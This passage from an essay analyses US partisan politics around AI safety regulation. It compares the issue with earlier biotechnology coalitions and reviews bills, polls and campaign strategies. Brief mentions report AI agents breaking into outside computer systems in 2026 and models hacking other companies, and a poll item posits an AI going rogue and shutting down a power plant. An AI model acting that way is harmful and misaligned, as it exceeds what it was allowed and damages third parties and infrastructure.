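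Republican signals on data centers are therefore mixed, while Democratic signals mostly oppose them. In the invented example of party signals, that combination shifted opinion in only one party. Here Republicans moved too, which suggests that people were reacting to the buildings and their bills as well as to their leaders. But 46% of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood, so many have yet to hear a signal. Trump's position could also change. In October he urged developers to pay local communities a "dividend", and a progressive strategist warned Democrats that Trump might switch sides altogether.

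Rasmussen Reports says opposition to data centers had a huge effect on the midterms. But in the post-election poll, only 1% of voters named AI as the issue behind their vote. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless most people thought of data centers as a cost-of-living issue.

Someone who worries that data centers will raise their electricity bill has no particular reason to want AI models tested for dangerous abilities, but AI safety could suffer if the two issues become linked. The fight over COVID-19 vaccines changed Republican views of childhood vaccines, and a party fight over data centers could similarly make Republicans suspicious of any restriction on AI.

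### Did biotechnology really lack these influences?

Biotechnology had weaker versions of all three influences. Genetically modified crops affected farmers' livelihoods mostly by giving them a product they wanted to buy. The closest match to AI's threat to jobs is cultivated meat, which Republican-led states banned partly to protect ranchers. AI threatens a wider range of workers, and Borwein and colleagues note that they include well-paid, highly educated people, who tend to be more culturally liberal than manual workers. Both parties could therefore face pressure to protect jobs.

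Biotechnology also caused international conflict. In 2003 the United States challenged Europe's moratorium on modified crops at the World Trade Organization. But that was a dispute with allies over corn exports, and presidents of both parties supported the industry, so it gave voters no reason to split by party. The AI competition is with China, a military rival, and people fear losing it in a way they did not fear losing corn exports.

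Opponents of genetically modified food distrusted large seed companies much as people now distrust AI companies. But they had no local construction projects to fight like today's data centers, which can raise neighbors' electricity bills.

These comparisons suggest keeping the biotechnology forecast for questions about testing and independent oversight, but expecting it to fail more often when a question mentions jobs, China or a local data center. They don't show how large its errors will be, because nobody has asked the same question with and without each of these subjects.

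*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a registered plan to randomly assign 600 to 800 people to reflect on an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that address different economic and social consequences of AI, and rate policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. If those who reflect on their economic group choose differently from the others, the way politicians present AI could determine which groups end up opposed.

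Data collection was due to end on November 1, 2026, and the registry lists no results. The design can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more in how the two sides of a group respond. Most effects of this kind are smaller, so finding no difference would not show that identity is unimportant.

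## Building support for AI safety that lasts across parties

Most Republicans and most Democrats want rules for AI, but agreement among voters often fails to produce a law. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) counted 106 policies that majorities of both parties supported in national surveys. The pollsters had chosen questions that drew support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the count doesn't measure how often the parties agree. The policies covered fourteen topics, including AI, and the program's director complained that Congress had failed to resolve more than a dozen of the issues.

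Campaigners on biotechnology had the same problem. Several times they formed *cross-party coalitions*, alliances of groups from both sides of politics that agree on a measure, often for different reasons.

### Coalitions over genes, clones and labels

In May 1995 about 180 leaders of Protestant, Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and other religious groups declared that they opposed patents on human and animal life, including human genes. Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing activist who had fought biotechnology since the 1970s, organized the appeal with United Methodist officials. Southern Baptists who agreed with Rifkin about little else signed it because they believed that living things were God's creations and not human inventions, while Rifkin objected mainly to companies owning life.

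The appeal attracted a lot of news coverage but did not produce a law. Its signatories shared an objection but had no bill to promote. Biotechnology companies replied that nobody would pay to develop new treatments without patents, which was awkward for religious groups that supported medical research. The signatories later got part of what they wanted. In 2004 Congress barred the patent office from granting patents on human organisms, and in 2011 it made the bar permanent. The Supreme Court ended patents on naturally occurring human DNA in 2013.

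Rifkin tried again with cloning in March 2002, when he and William Kristol, a conservative editor, published a joint article in the *Los Angeles Times* urging a ban. Dozens of left-wing writers and activists also supported a ban. Conservatives wanted to protect embryos, while people on the left feared that companies would pay poor women for their eggs and that parents would order custom-designed children. The House had already voted for a full ban in 2001 by 265 to 162, with 63 Democrats in favor.

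The two sides kept their own reasons without harming the alliance. It failed in the Senate because the ban it demanded also covered research cloning. California passed a narrower ban that covered only cloning to produce a child, temporarily in 1997 under a Republican governor and permanently in 2002 under a Democrat.

The campaign for labels on genetically modified food asked companies only to tell people what they were selling. People who feared for their health and people who disliked seed companies could both support that without settling who was right. Legislators in Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws almost unanimously in 2013, although neither law would take effect until other states passed similar ones. Vermont's law had no such condition, and it led Congress to pass a compromise in 2016. That compromise split the coalition. The Organic Trade Association accepted it, while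 other organic groups denounced it for letting companies replace a printed label with a scannable code.

A fourth coalition won outright with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops health insurers and employers from using people's genetic test results against them. It passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1, and George W. Bush signed it. Liberals saw it as a civil rights law, and opponents of abortion made sure it also covered the genetic information of fetuses. Members of Congress had introduced the first version thirteen years earlier.

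Members of all four coalitions had different reasons for their support, so keeping those reasons separate cannot explain why only some coalitions succeeded. The measures that became law were narrower than the ones that failed, and each was a specific text that legislators could vote on. No presidential nominee had made gene discrimination or food labels a campaign issue before Congress acted. But Bush and Kerry had fought over stem cells before Congress passed its first bill to fund the research, which Bush vetoed.

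### A vote against something and a statement for something

In 2025 Republican leaders added a provision to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors and forty attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the whole provision. The Senate deleted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

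The margin exaggerates the agreement, because the moratorium was certain to lose by the time senators voted, and even Cruz voted to delete it. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that the alliance was broad because nobody who cared about any harm from AI wanted to give up state laws for nothing in return. Unions, child safety groups and state officials could all vote no without agreeing on what the rules should be.

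They have found it much harder to agree on a law. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published in mid-2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and made them easier to enforce, in exchange for preempting many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the preemption without mentioning the safety rules. Leicht, who liked the draft, argues that most members of the alliance would never trade state laws for rules on frontier AI alone.

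A broad alliance has also called for action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Vatican on AI.

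The statement is much like the 1995 appeal on patents. It is short, and prominent people from both sides signed it, but they did not say who would enforce the ban or how. Signing also required very little of a politician or celebrity. The statement is good evidence that people as far apart as Bannon and Rice will publicly express the same worry, but only weak evidence that they would support the same bill.

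### State laws and federal bills

State legislators have passed narrower rules with votes from both parties. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It passed the state Senate in June 2025 by 58 to 1, although Republicans held about a third of the seats, and the Assembly by 119 to 22. The governor signed a weaker version. In Texas, legislators began with broad duties for companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring. They cut the bill to some disclosure rules and a ban on a few deliberate abuses, and it passed with hardly any votes against.

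According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the RAISE Act is almost identical to California's SB 53, and other states have borrowed from both. Of nine such transparency bills, Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties. But requiring a company to publish its safety plan is a mild demand, and the largest developers were already publishing theirs.

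Federal bills would require more. The table lists the main proposals from Solender's account of Congress in September, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | What it would do |
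|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley | Richard Blumenthal | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Make developers of the most powerful systems able to slow them or shut them down |
| FRONTIER Act, first version (July 2026) | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin | Lori Trahan | Require audits and incident reports under uniform national standards |
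| FRONTIER Act, revised (late 2026) | None | Lori Trahan | Set up evaluations by independent organizations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (late 2026) | None | Adam Schiff | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | Celeste Maloy | Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards |

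All three of the late-2026 bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, but it may have lost Obernolte's support. He was the lead sponsor of the first FRONTIER Act, which promised companies a single national standard. He has not signed on to the revised version, which lets states go further, though Trahan says the two are still talking. One bill is not enough to establish that preemption was the reason. But food companies accepted federal labeling in 2016 because it removed the threat of fifty different rules, and AI companies also want to avoid that. A frontier AI bill that attracts many Republican votes will probably include some preemption.

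The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, which is the closest Congress has come to the demand in the Statement on Superintelligence. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The sponsors of a bipartisan AI safety bill defend it in different ways. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that have hacked other companies. Maloy, who represents Utah, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" and stresses that the bill leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Letting states go further therefore appeals both to a progressive who wants stricter rules and to a conservative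 who distrusts Washington.

A bill with one Republican sponsor in the House still needs far more Republican support to become law. If Democrats lost no Senate seats of their own in November, they will have 54 seats, six short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes, including at least 13 from Republicans.

### How long the window stays open

The timing is also difficult. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, January 2026) predicted a brief opening for legislation just after the midterms. Members of the new Congress would want to show they had done something about AI, and Vice President JD Vance, a likely presidential candidate, would not want the administration to veto a popular compromise. The opening would close when the presidential primaries began in earnest, probably in late 2027. Candidates would then need to stand out from rivals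 in their own party, and a bipartisan deal would take away an issue they could campaign on.

Politicians are already campaigning on AI. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described Democrats using anxiety about AI to rally supporters before the midterms were over. On November 13, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported an organized effort to answer voters' concerns about AI before the presidential election. By December, the leading candidates had taken clearly different positions on AI, according to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

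Some of those lines run within the parties. Leicht expected Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, to attack Vance from the technology-skeptical side, and moderate and left-wing Democrats to fight each other over AI. Arguments inside both parties would be much less likely to split the public along party lines than a 2028 contest between a nominee who wants binding safety rules and one who does not.

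### Testing the messages

A coalition whose members keep their own reasons for supporting AI safety has to know which reasons persuade which people. Toscano and Stone (2026) tried to find out in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, most of them in five Republican-voting states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and closely contested Michigan, along with a national sample.

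Respondents read quotations from five well-known people without learning who had written them. The order was random, and the figures are for voters nationally.

| Source of the quotation | Main idea | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgment as part of their work | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
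| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's adviser | The US should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has made, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

The ranking is less informative than it looks because some quotations make stronger claims than others. Few people are against moral judgment, whereas Andreessen's quotation makes a sweeping claim about the history of civilization. Hawley's result is more surprising, since 44% agreed with a harsh attack on the whole technology. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's optimistic message, compared with 31% for Andreessen's. None of the five quotations mentioned testing models or any other safety rule.

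Hiding the names also limits what the test can show about parties, because the test measured how persuasive the words were, and a party signal depends on who is speaking. A Democrat who agreed with Hawley's words might have rejected them under his name, just as people responded differently to Kahan's arguments about the HPV vaccine when the experts making them swapped sides. Repeating the test with names attached to half of the quotations would show how much of the agreement remains when people know who is speaking.

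Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on voting. Each person heard about a Republican or Democratic candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. People said whether the position would make them more or less likely to support the candidate. Liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Republican voters nationwide were fairly neutral about limiting state regulation, but those in the 17 states where Trump did best were less likely to support Republican candidates who favored it.

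Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair. But people are bad at predicting what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the answers with caution. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between a candidate's AI policy and the candidate's party.

The institute is not a neutral sponsor, since it had publicly opposed preemption before the survey. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that Toscano had also urged Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement on AI. Toscano and Stone cite respondents' complaints that the questions favored the AI industry as evidence that the questions did not favor its critics. But their claim that no pro-AI position wins votes for politicians goes further than their results, because they found that Republicans in states that vote Democratic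 preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption.

The survey counts against one prediction from biotechnology, that conservatives would be less supportive of making AI companies liable. About 80% of voters nationally wanted Congress to make the companies liable for harm to children, and support was strong among Republican-leaning voters. 69% of voters favored heavy fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and support tended to be higher in the conservative states than in the country as a whole. The prediction rested on a party-line vote over an insurance bill about racial discrimination, which was probably a poor guide to opinion on suicide and sabotage.

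### What the campaign against modified crops suggests about protest

Coalitions can also pressure politicians through protest. In 2023, a researcher who had taken part in protests against AI used the historical literature and a survey of six historians to study how European campaigners had turned governments against genetically modified crops. The researcher concluded that small protests can have large effects if the public is already uneasy, because a few people in costume can get as much press coverage as a march.

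Europe's campaigners against modified crops had two advantages that AI protesters lacked in 2023. They had allies in office, since Green parties belonged to several governments. They also benefited from what the study calls trigger events, which are shocking, highly publicized incidents that make people pay attention. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep were both trigger events, although neither involved modified crops. According to the study, AI protesters had little chance of winning a pause in development soon without such advantages.

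It advised them to talk about injustice, such as a few executives taking risks with everyone's lives, because arguments about the probability of disaster rarely move people to act. It also advised them to ally with artists and other workers whose livelihoods AI threatens, and not to sabotage computer chip supplies, because that would turn supporters away. It found mixed evidence on disruptive but nonviolent protest.

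The author was much more confident about the history than about the lessons, which took only about ten hours of extra research. Parts of the study are also out of date. In 2026, swarms of AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited this when they pressed for a vote. Protesters now have a trigger event and some allies in office.

The advice about injustice could help or hurt a cross-party coalition. Blaming rich executives appeals to populists in both parties, and Hawley's quotation did well in the message test. But blaming executives would repel Republicans like Obernolte, who want rules that AI companies can accept, and possibly the safety researchers who work at those companies.

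### Three strategies

Campaigners disagree about how to treat the parties. Some want to keep party labels off AI safety for as long as possible by supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties and presenting testing as a technical problem, much as scientists did with the ozone layer. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting ozone-destroying chemicals, by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. The essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* adds a practical reason to work with Republicans, who will hold the presidency until at least 2028 and could win it again. If dangerous AI arrives before then, a movement that only Democrats listen to will be of little use.

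The biggest risk of this approach is that the agreement is shallow. Voters have told pollsters that they want safety testing, but no pollster has asked them to weigh it against a drawback such as higher prices, and support for tougher rules on food additives fell by 13 points when KFF mentioned higher prices. The Senate's 99–1 vote only removed a moratorium that was already going to fail. State legislators of both parties have agreed mostly on publishing plans and reporting accidents. A campaign that avoids offending anyone may never find out whether its supporters would back a rule that delayed a popular product or cost a local employer money.

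Other campaigners would accept that support for AI safety will come mainly from one party and try to win there. Leicht, who disagrees, fairly summarizes their argument that Democrats will drive technology regulation and that no Democrat can build a majority against labor unions, child safety groups and public opinion. A partisan law can also last. The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, passed in 2010 with no Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they controlled Congress and the White House.

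That law survived partly because millions of people would have lost their insurance without it. A rule on testing AI models would be much easier to repeal because hardly anyone would notice the loss. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within hours of taking office, and federal policy on fetal tissue research has changed with each recent president. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a campaigner with long experience on the left, warns that a left–right split over AI would mean "a lot of trouble", but considers such a split almost inevitable.

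A related proposal is to concentrate on the presidency. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that a president who was sincerely concerned about AI could slow development and force companies to take safety measures. This would not require 60 votes in the Senate, and campaigners could work in both parties' primaries. But presidential orders are the easiest rules for the next president to undo.

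The third strategy is to make a separate case to each side and combine the cases only in the text of a bill. Leicht argues that a law can get 60 votes only if the case for AI safety is "available in all languages", with different organizations and donors speaking to national security conservatives, populists and moderates who like technology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), written by officials who worked on AI for presidents of different parties, shows how part of this might sound. It starts from the risk to national security.

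Making a separate case to each audience can bring in the partisan triggers that divided state legislatures, because each audience attaches its own causes. Arguing about workers invites a fight over unions, and arguing about China makes rules look like a handicap. Reporters and opponents will also notice if a group says different things to different audiences. Leicht proposes having many groups that each believe what they say, but more groups make it harder for anyone to negotiate on behalf of them all. The left-wing campaigner who fears polarization suggests ways to interest conservatives in AI safety but refuses to pretend to be conservative.

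The choice depends partly on how much more easily one party could pass a law and how much sooner the other party would repeal it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law with votes from both parties has a 20% chance of passing and a 90% chance of surviving the next change of government, while a law from one party has a 35% chance of passing and a 40% chance of surviving:

0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14

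The cross-party law is the better bet on these figures. The one-party law would be better if its chance of surviving rose above about 51%, which could happen if companies built their testing around the rule and no longer wanted it repealed. The comparison also does not account for how strict each law is, and a one-party law might well be stricter.

A 35% chance is too high for the next two years. Until Trump leaves office in January 2029, almost any federal law on AI safety will need Republican votes in the Senate, and many more of them if he vetoes it. Building separate cases for one narrow bill is therefore the most promising of the three strategies in the short run, and the closest to how the law on genetic discrimination passed. A recorded vote on the SAFE AI Act would be the first real test of the agreement that keeps appearing in polls, because Republicans who voted for it would be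 defying the president, and the companies it regulates could spend millions against them.
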